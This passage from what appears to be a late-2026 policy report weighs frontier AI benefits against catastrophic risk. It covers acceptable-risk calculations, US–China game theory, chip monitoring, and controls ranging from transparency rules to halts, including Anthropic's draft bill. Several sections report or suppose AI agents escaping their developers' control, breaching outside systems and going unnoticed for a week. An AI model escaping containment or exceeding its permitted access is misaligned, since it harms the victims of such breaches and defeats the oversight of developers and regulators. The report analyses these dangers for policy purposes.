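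Almost any restriction would pass that test, and so would the opposite policy, since somebody could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that frontier AI will save humanity from a plague. A practical remedy is to leave out any danger or rescue unless someone can describe how it would happen and what observation would change the estimate. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but without it every decision would depend on the largest number anyone could imagine.

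Future generations still deserve some weight, and Jones tests giving them more. With infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, largely because the model adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and longer lives mean a larger population. In effect, additional people in the future compensate for a nine-in-ten chance that everyone alive now will die. Hardly any voter would accept that trade, so the result seems a better reason to distrust this way of adding up welfare than to take the risk.

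Averages also don't show who gains and who bears the risk. Under the 7 − 1/*c* formula, a person with half the average consumption should accept a risk of up to 3.1% for the gain in the first row of the formula's table, while a person with twice the average should accept only 0.6%. The poorer person should accept more risk because they need the money more, but this assumes that both get the same percentage rise. If the gains went mainly to people who own shares in AI companies, the poorer person would be taking the risk for nothing, and the acceptable level would be zero. The same applies to countries that get little of the growth and no vote on the policy. An official can at least repeat the calculation for each income group, using a forecast of who will receive the gains.

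### Who may set the limit

Economists can't settle how much a life is worth, how much future people count or whether the poor should share a risk that mainly enriches others. AI companies now decide much of this themselves. According to SCL, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard evidence that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge whether their own systems meet them. The first of the ten gaps it lists is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

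The committee concludes that these decisions must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would set the limits, and a regulator would enforce them. The public would be entitled to know who set each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham has similarly said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

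President Trump also wants an elected person in charge, but without a published limit. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But a company can't plan for a limit that exists only in one person's judgement, and a legislature can't check whether the president has kept to it.

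Ministers have a reason to accept too much risk, because growth can help them at the next election, while a catastrophe may come after they have left office. The committee's division of work would limit this if ministers had to publish the risk they were accepting and the benefit they expected, then defend both in a parliamentary vote. AISI could publish its evidence separately, so that MPs could see where ministers had departed from it.

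Opinion polls suggest that the public wants more caution than current policy requires. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In an American poll for the Future of Life Institute later that year, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

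Campaign groups paid for both polls, and these questions didn't mention what people would give up by being cautious. "Proven safe" also sounds like a demand for zero risk, a standard the same people don't apply to cars or medicines. The polls are fair evidence that people want rules, but they don't measure how much risk people would accept for a given benefit.

A government could find out more by asking about the trade-off directly. It could ask one group whether they would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe in return for incomes 9% higher in ten years, and ask other groups the same question with a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the answers hardly differed between groups, people probably hadn't taken in the probabilities, which is common when they are small. A citizens' jury that met for several days and questioned experts from both sides would give ministers a better idea of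 what an informed public would accept.

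## Allowing for rival states and developers abroad

A restriction is worth the benefits it gives up only if it lowers the risk, and one country's restriction may not. If the United States stopped training frontier models and China carried on, Americans would lose the benefits and still face much of the danger. In *The Closing Window*, an August paper from MIRI, Barnett (2026) argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. For restraint to last, each side would therefore need a way to check on the others.

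### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build the next generation of frontier models. Either way, both keep their specialised AI and existing general models. A country gains 10 points by building. If only one builds, it gains another 10 from its military and commercial lead, and the other loses 10. Each country would lose 1,000 points in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The table shows A's expected result in three cases, using invented numbers.

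| Case | Chance of catastrophe if one builds / both build | Both build | Only B builds | Only A builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers add up | 3% / 6% | −50 | −40 | −10 | 0 |
| One builder is enough | 5.5% / 6% | −50 | −65 | −35 | 0 |
| Danger is small | 1% / 1.2% | −2 | −20 | +10 | 0 |

When dangers add up and both countries build, for example, A gets 10 points of benefit minus 6% of 1,000, which comes to −50.

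If country B is going to build anyway, country A loses 10 points by holding back and gains 10 by building, a difference of 20 before counting the risk of catastrophe. A should hold back only if that cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. If each builder adds to the danger, perhaps because each country's laboratories might lose control of their own models, A's restraint cuts the chance by 3 percentage points, and A does better by stopping even though B carries on. If one builder is enough to create most of the danger, A's restraint cuts the chance by only half a percentage point, so A does better by building.

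Verification matters most in the other two cases. When one builder is enough, neither country would gain by cheating on an agreement, and the only reason to build is fear that the other will. With these numbers, A should hold back if it sees more than a 30% chance that B will hold back too. Even rough evidence, such as satellite pictures of data centres, might persuade A of that.

When the danger is small, a country that builds in secret gets 10 points instead of 0, so a promise not to build isn't enough. If inspectors catch the cheating early, the other country builds too, and both end up at −2. Cheating is then worse than complying, on average, only if inspectors catch more than about 83% of attempts. If a country caught cheating also loses 20 points through trade sanctions, that threshold falls to about 31%.

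The table leaves out smaller steps. A country might lose only one point from a short delay for better safeguards, like the one Anthropic announced in November. The delay would then need to cut the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, and could be worthwhile without any agreement.

### The case for racing

The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, quotes the president's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump doesn't want to share America's lead with China. A common argument for this position is that China wouldn't stop if America did. In *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, Marr predicts that the technology would "leap ahead" in China if Western politicians ordered a halt.

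Some people go further and claim that a lead in AI could be militarily decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. Co-author Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and opposes racing, but the paper quotes the doctrine's supporters directly.

Their argument starts with AI that can do most AI research. The first country to have it would improve its models faster than its rivals, so its lead would grow. If capability doubles every eight months, a country that is six months ahead has models about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lead makes them eight times as capable. The leader could then use its models to design missile defences, drone swarms and cyberweapons that stop an enemy from retaliating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,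 thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against a country with nuclear weapons.

Supporters don't necessarily want to use such power to attack. Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait until it was clearly winning, then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States wouldn't interfere in China's affairs.

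### The replies

The doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it builds. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with the view that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, in which case winning the race only determines where the catastrophe starts. AISI's doubts about today's safety techniques count against the assumption. Accidents can also cross borders before anyone wins. VOA reports, for example, that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal.

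A lead is also hard to keep because a rival can steal the model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but Barnett points out that a cluster of only a few can run it, so a thief who copies the weights avoids most of the cost. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A country that races without much better security could end up supplying its rival. But a stolen model wouldn't give the thief the chips to run millions of copies or the staff to build its successor.

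Rivals can also match a capability legally, because the computing needed to reach it keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly fall ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Late in 2026, several companies are still competing at the frontier. So far, the evidence suggests that rivals are more likely to catch up quickly than to face an unbeatable lead. That could change if AI does more of the research, because a six-month-old copy would then be worth much less. Officials should watch whether the gap between the best American and Chinese models widens as this happens.

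Even a decisive lead might be dangerous to pursue. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to act first, and Aschenbrenner himself worries about "last-ditch" military sabotage. The race argument is a serious objection to a halt by one country alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that both sides can check, or to safeguards that delay development by only a few weeks.

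### What a middle power can do

Britain has few frontier developers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the others are American or Chinese, and British law can do little to control them unless they have staff, customers or computers in Britain. If British laboratories accounted for a twentieth of a 4% risk from frontier AI, banning their frontier work would reduce the risk by at most 0.2 percentage points, rather than the full 4, and by less if the researchers moved abroad.

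Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should first prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it worldwide. Britain would lose little from a ban because it does so little of this work, but for the same reason its ban may not impress the American or Chinese governments.

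Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are even harder to control. According to Barnett, the weights of the top models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. A law could stop hospitals and banks from using a particular model, but criminals would keep their copies.

Britain has some influence over companies that want British customers. AISI's tests are voluntary, but Parliament could make them a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. A company that earned $2 billion a year there would probably accept a test that cost it $20 million, but it wouldn't abandon its next model to keep those sales. Companies do sometimes withdraw products, as Apple did in 2025 when it removed its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the government demanded access to their data. Britain would be harder to ignore if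 it asked for the same tests as the EU, whose AI Act already covers foreign companies that sell general-purpose models there.

Britain can also inspect data centres on its own soil. A licence could require their operators to report large training runs and name the customer. The Prime Minister's Office says the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will bring data centres under tougher rules, but these concern cyberattacks and disruption. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks Britain could gain influence by embracing open-weight models and greatly expanding its data centres. More data centres would bring more computing power under British inspection, though developers could rent computers elsewhere. Embracing open-weight models is hard to reconcile with restricting frontier AI.

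Testing expertise is probably Britain's best asset. Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries, many of which couldn't build such an institute themselves. If ten governments accepted AISI's results, a developer could take one set of tests instead of ten, which would give it a reason to cooperate. This works only while companies give AISI access to their models.

Britain benefits diplomatically from not being a contender. Burnham told MPs that it was in a special position to mediate between the United States and China, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *英首相拟推动全球AI监管机制 Anthropic表示支持*. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that King Charles helped to launch ten principles for responsible AI on 4 December, with representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia present. The event showed that Britain can bring the companies together, but the principles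 don't bind them.

Britain can also prepare for harm from abroad that it can't prevent. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Narayan, the AI minister, has advised people to open a second bank account in case of attacks. Such precautions are useful whether or not other countries show restraint.

### The US–China dialogue

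American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November 2024, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

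The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. This changed when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the US and Chinese governments, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue. In September they formally established it, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue".

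An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a conflict. Suppose an American company's agent escaped and shut down a Chinese hospital. Beijing might take this for an attack unless Washington quickly explained what had happened and how to stop the agent. But Washington could do so only if the company had noticed and reported the escape, and OpenAI took a week to notice the escape in July. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that when the White House announced the channel, it gave no starting date and did not define the incidents the channel would cover.

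The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out a broader agenda before Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November. According to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, he wanted the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to keep people in control of the technology. He also said they should have no illusions about their rivalry. None of this commits either country to build less. The dialogue would help a later agreement mainly by getting officials used to sharing sensitive information.

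### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. It would have four parts:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
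- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine.

The fourth part is the closest to promoting specialised AI, but the Compact as proposed doesn't ask anyone to stop building frontier models.

AISI is due to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Lianhe Zaobao reports that AISI hopes frontier companies will adopt them, and that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic supports the plan and says no single company or country can do this alone.

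The American government is the main obstacle. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), which relays an analysis by Politico, compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial rules after the 2008 crisis. But Brown's summit created the Financial Stability Board, the kind of body that Washington now opposes, and Brown could persuade the other members by pointing to a crisis that had already happened. The Americans might more readily accept common standards applied by existing national institutes.

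Burnham could go ahead with a smaller coalition. Without the United States and China, most of its members would be countries that don't build frontier models, so its influence would come from their combined markets. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called in June for a coalition led by the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

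Time is also short. The Straits Times reports that Burnham admitted the world can't wait until November 2027 to act. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. If that length keeps doubling every five months, models could handle tasks about five times as long by the time leaders meet in Manchester.

### A verified halt

A halt to frontier development would go much further than the Compact. Barnett builds on MIRI's draft treaty, which would limit training and research. To enforce these limits, states would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and let other states check their compliance.

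Developers could keep training specialised models only if the monitoring worked. Inspectors would have to distinguish training a protein model from training a new chatbot without seeing every company's secrets. Barnett says that if rivals didn't trust the monitoring, states might have to switch the chips off as a last resort, which would stop specialised AI too. The monitoring equipment is still being prototyped and would have to withstand tampering by a government.

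Research could also undermine the halt. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, and the treaty leaves training below 10²² FLOP unsupervised. Developers could train the model below that limit after a little over four years at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, or just over one year at the fastest. Inspectors might interview researchers about their work, but secret military programmes would be hard to rule out.

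No major power has agreed to such a halt, and Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept the inspections today. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But copies of a model are harder to count than missiles, and nobody can yet prove to a rival that they have deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants any halt to begin before a catastrophically dangerous model exists.

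### What governments must prepare early

Barnett's more practical argument is that governments could lose the ability to halt development before they decide whether they want to. The table lists some ways he thinks this could happen.

| What governments could lose | Could they recover it? | What they can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where AI chips are | With difficulty | Find existing stockpiles, fight smuggling, require new chips to confirm their location |
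| A chip industry small enough to watch | With difficulty | Limit exports of chip-making equipment |
| The chance to stop before a dangerous model exists | Almost certainly not | Make developers report capabilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Rivals' willingness to accept inspection | Yes | Share the locations of major data centres, keep talking |

He recommends starting now because nobody can say in advance when it will be too late. Most of these steps would also help a government enforce ordinary safety rules, even if it never wanted a halt.

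But the steps have drawbacks that Barnett discusses only briefly. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting computing power, which would strengthen the few companies that own the largest data centres. Chips that must confirm their location would also give whoever runs the system power over every other country's AI, and many governments might refuse to buy them.

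Britain controls little of the chip industry, but it could fund monitoring equipment and let American and Chinese inspectors try it in a British data centre that trains only specialised models. The trial would show how often inspectors mistook permitted training for prohibited training, and neither the United States nor China would have to open its own sites first.

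## Choosing what to support and what to restrict

Until rivals accept inspections like these, a government has to rely on what it can fund and restrict at home. Few people object to funding better AI for reading medical scans or forecasting the weather. Restrictions are harder to choose, because stronger ones cost more and give officials more power to misuse.

### Support for specialised AI

The table gives one current example of each main kind of support.

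| Kind of support | Example | Budget or target |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | OpenBind, a British project that measures how drug-like molecules attach to proteins | Up to £8 million of public money |
| Public computing | Britain's AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers | Twenty times its 2025 capacity by 2030 |
| Procurement | The Ministry of Defence's purchases of drones, AI and other new technology | At least 10% of the equipment budget |
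| Trials under relaxed rules | "Regulatory sandboxes" under the EU's AI Act | At least one in every member state |
| Faster approval in medicine | "Innovator passports" for new NHS technology | One assessment that every NHS body can rely on |
| Faster approval in transport | British pilots of self-driving taxis | A start in spring 2026, ahead of the full rules in late 2027 |

Providing data can be the cheapest way for a ministry to support specialised AI. Specialised models often lack examples to learn from, and no single company gains enough from collecting them. Some biological data could also improve tools for designing pathogens, so a ministry should keep data on dangerous human viruses out of open collections.

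Public computers meant for specialised AI can also be used to train frontier models. Britain's target for 2030 is 420 AI exaFLOPs, or 4.2 × 10²⁰ simple calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, the whole system could train a genome model the size of Evo 2 in about three hours, or reach California's computing threshold for a frontier model in a week. Grants of computing time should therefore specify the task, and the operator should check that large training runs match it.

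Spending targets don't measure whether the technology works. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027. This target rewards installation and includes general-purpose systems. A health ministry could instead withhold part of the payment for an AI scan reader until hospitals confirm that fewer cancers appear between screening rounds.

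Sandboxes and faster approvals work best when repeated paperwork causes the delay. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in an EU sandbox avoids fines under the AI Act but remains liable if it harms someone. An innovator passport saves a second hospital from repeating the first one's assessment. Neither a sandbox nor a passport replaces a clinical trial, and doctors would soon stop trusting a scheme that approved products faster by accepting weaker evidence.

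### Controls from lightest to heaviest

To compare the costs of controls on frontier AI, suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, including $20 billion from its newest model.

The lightest control is a transparency rule that makes developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk and what their tests found. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach in state laws and bills, including those of California, New York and Illinois. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a team of 20 people costing $500,000 each would take 0.02% of that revenue. Publication helps outsiders notice neglected dangers, but it doesn't make a model safer by itself. The rule has failed if an incident involves a danger that the developer's reports never mentioned.

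**Incident reporting.** Developers must report serious failures to the government, which helps other companies avoid repeating them. California generally allows 15 days, while New York's law and the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allow 72 hours. The main burden is the monitoring needed to detect an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start only when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has happened, so they wouldn't include the week in July when OpenAI hadn't noticed its escaped agent. A regulator should record how often victims or staff report an incident before the developer does.

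Independent auditors can find weaknesses that a developer has missed or hidden, including in models the developer uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers hire an auditor every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also need a government-licensed body to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines "adequate" as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so auditors would have to make the same uncertain comparison as ministers.

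Even a $50 million audit would cost the developer only 0.1% of its revenue, so knowledge is scarcer than money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a similar plan, warns that the audits and severe-risk tests depend on methods that don't yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would also protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which might attract firms to the work but would give them one less reason to be careful. A developer that changes auditor after a critical report may be looking for a more lenient one.

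**Testing before release** can catch dangerous abilities before criminals get them. The EU already requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulating attacks. Mollenkamp reports that an order President Trump signed in June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports a Senate bill that would make developers give the government information about their systems before release. A two-week test would postpone about $770 million of the example developer's revenue, though the developer might recover most of that later. Testing has failed if users soon find a dangerous ability it missed. It also comes too late for a model that escapes during training or internal use.

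**A power to halt** lets an official or judge stop a model that has become dangerous. It is the first control on the scale that could interrupt a loss of control. The European Commission can order a general-purpose model off the EU market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days and, after a formal finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. A 45-day halt would cost the example developer about $2.5 billion, and hospitals or banks that relied on the model would need a substitute. The power fails if the order comes after people have copied the weights, or if officials use it to punish a company they dislike.

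In Britain, Alex Sobel has proposed a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. Sobel accepts in an article for PoliticsHome that such a power has limits and wouldn't settle what to do about superintelligence.

**Licensing** requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, which shifts the burden of proof from the government to the company. China comes closest to this, with security assessments and registration for public chatbots, although its checks focus on political content. Licensing could reduce risks both inside laboratories and after release, but it also delays safe models and favours companies that can afford lawyers. Warning signs include training runs just below the legal threshold and developers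 moving abroad.

A ban removes the danger only if the government can enforce it, and it gives up all the benefits that depend on the banned systems. ControlAI's bill would make it an offence to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, punishable by up to life imprisonment. The same maximum would apply to prohibited work on automated AI research, even if nobody had built a superintelligence. Good intentions would be no defence, and the ban would bind the Crown, including the armed forces. Designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it and why. Large chip purchases with no plausible product to explain them would be one sign of evasion.

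### Where the laws and bills stand

| Law or bill | Heaviest control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Power to halt | In force, with fines for general-purpose developers possible since August |
| California's SB 53 | Incident reporting | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reporting | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's law | Independent audit | Passed, with the audit duty still to start |
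| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Power to halt | Before a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Power to halt, through a court | Not introduced, and Anthropic has promised changes |
| UK superintelligence bill | Prohibition | No government support |

The Illinois entry comes from *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), and the committee stage comes from LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government may still take narrower action on national security risks.

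The penalties vary widely. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose AI 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for the company in the example. ControlAI's bill would allow 10%, or $5 billion, and the court would order the destruction of the forbidden model. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and New York's rises to $3 million for repeat offences.

The FRONTIER Act sets a fine of up to $10 million a day for defying a halt. The example model earns about $55 million a day, so the company could pay the maximum fine every day and still keep most of the money. The ten-year prison sentence for wilful violations would probably deter executives more.

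The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, so a weak federal law could leave the public with less protection than it has now. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies need the power to set and update safety standards, which California's law lacks. Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a comment on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI, argues that any federal law must replace state rules because a mixture of them is costly and confusing. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) adds that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which makes the stricter proposals less likely to pass soon.

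Britain has much more to do. SCL lists the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in British safeguards. The second column shows how far a British law copied from the FRONTIER Act would fill them.

| Gap in British safeguards | Would a copy of the FRONTIER Act fill it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Yes, though at a high level of harm |
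| No legal power to gain access to models | Partly, through auditors |
| No independent check of developers' safety claims | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | Partly |
| No compulsory, independently checked assessment before deployment | Partly, because audits need not come before release |
| No compulsory reports of incidents and near misses | Mostly for incidents, hardly for near misses |
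| No power to restrict or halt unsafe work | Yes, for imminent catastrophes |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Partly, by requiring a new risk report |
| Poor arrangements for liability and compensation | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

The committee would go further and let a regulator pause risky training before a catastrophe is imminent. That power matters more than most of the reporting duties, because several of the worst dangers could arise before a model is released.

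### Three cases under Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic showed members of Congress its own bill in the autumn of 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

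Suppose Commerce takes ten days to prepare its request and the judge takes five to decide. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for harm, but would let the commerce secretary issue a temporary order immediately in an emergency. A hypothetical stricter rule, similar to what the Commons committee wants, would allow a 30-day pause whenever agents escape or an evaluator can't confirm that safeguards work. Developers would also need an evaluator's approval before release, and could appeal only after stopping.

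| Case | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agents break into three companies and cause $40 million of damage | Report required, halt unlikely | Report required, halt unlikely | Stops the developer within about a day |
| Ten days before release, an evaluator finds that a model can help beginners make a deadly virus | Stops the model on about day 18, eight days after release | Stops it on about day 4 | Never permits the release |
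| A developer lets a model run most of its AI research, and the evaluator can't check the work | No halt | No halt without evidence of imminent catastrophe | Stops the work until somebody can check it |

In the first case, Commerce could get a halt under either bill by showing that the agents might soon cause a much larger disaster, because the test covers possible harm as well as past harm. The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the July attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have triggered anything at the draft's threshold. That is probably right about a halt but not about reporting. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

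Speed matters in the second case because, if the developer had published the model's weights on day 10, the judge's order would have had little effect on people who already had copies. The third case falls outside the draft because nothing catastrophic is imminent. Anthropic (2026) named automated research as one of four priority risks in its June framework, but the draft's grounds for a halt cover only the other three.

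Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that a halt would not apply to a model likely to kill only a few people, or to one used for fraud. The FRONTIER Act does cover theft by deception when an AI acts without meaningful human oversight, but thousands of small frauds might not count as the single incident the Act requires.

A high threshold is easier to defend for a long halt. Stopping the example model for 30 days would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue, while 50 deaths are valued at $500 million, using the American figure of $10 million a life. But if the disaster would kill a million people, the halt would be worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of disaster by only one in 6,000. The draft's requirement that harm be imminent and its slow procedure are therefore worse faults than its high threshold for harm.

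Other details make a halt even harder. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), Nathan Calvin, a supporter of stronger safety laws, says Commerce would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the harm, and the judge would have to consider the cost to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objects that evaluators wouldn't need a government licence, so they might compete to offer the least demanding audit. He also says the draft gives auditors better access than the FRONTIER Act does.

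Cimino replies that the harm threshold comes from California law and that the government could abuse a power to halt models. Anthropic suggested a reasonable compromise in its June framework, under which an agency could act immediately in an emergency, but its order would lapse unless a court upheld it.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic had recently been through a halt without such safeguards. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to force the company to suspend its newest models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

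Export controls let the government restrict who may receive sensitive goods and technology from American companies. Congress designed them mainly to keep these from foreign rivals and exempted most decisions under them from ordinary court review. That made them quick to use against a new model when no AI law existed. But they don't specify how dangerous a model must be before the government stops it, or how safe it must become before the developer can resume.

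Ramzanali and Lenhart say the restrictions ended through informal negotiations, as did a reported White House effort to limit OpenAI's next release. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the June suspension reduced the danger or only delayed it. Thezvi thinks the suspension damaged relations with allies and made American technology look unreliable.

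A statute could keep the speed and remove some of the arbitrariness. Under the FRONTIER Act, before making a final order to halt a model, the government would have to give written reasons, offer a chance for a hearing and set conditions for lifting the halt. The Act would also bar any official, including the president, from using another law to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still get round this by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model from China. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit export controls as well.

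### When to review the rules

Review dates should match how fast the technology is advancing. At AISI's recent doubling rate, the cyber tasks that models can complete would more than double in length within six months. ControlAI's bill would make ministers reassess its required precautions at least every six months. The FRONTIER Act allows a year for its rules on safety frameworks and two years for its coverage thresholds.

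A more serious flaw is that, under its review of thresholds, officials could raise the compute threshold when chips become cheaper but couldn't lower it when developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing. A better law would permit changes in both directions and require a review as soon as a listed finding appeared. The figures below are illustrative.

| Finding | Change to the rules |
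|---|---|
| A developer takes more than 24 hours to notice an escaped agent | Pause similar tests until containment passes an outside check |
| A new trial finds that current models double beginners' success at laboratory work | Require tests for biological risks before release |
| A model below the compute threshold matches regulated models on dangerous tasks | Lower the threshold or add a capability test |
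| Developers detect and stop every agent in two years of surprise drills | Reduce the frequency of containment inspections |
| Repeated independent tests find that a class of models adds no danger beyond existing tools | Remove that class from the strictest duties |
| A subsidised specialised tool doesn't improve results after two years | End the subsidy and fund another tool |

Loosening controls should usually require more evidence than tightening them, because a government can lift an unnecessary pause but can't recall a model's weights once they are published. The strictest controls should still expire after a year unless ministers publish the evidence for renewing them. Otherwise, a rule made after one frightening incident could remain in force for decades, even if later tests showed that the danger had gone.

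## What happened to earlier regulators with two goals

A government that sets up a regulator to apply these rules may be tempted to give it a dual mandate, which is a legal duty both to promote an industry and to control its dangers. Governments have given agencies dual mandates for nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and in the best-known cases they later removed them.

### Why one goal crowds out another

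Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a dispute about schools to introduce the main problem. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores say that teachers would spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity or good writing.

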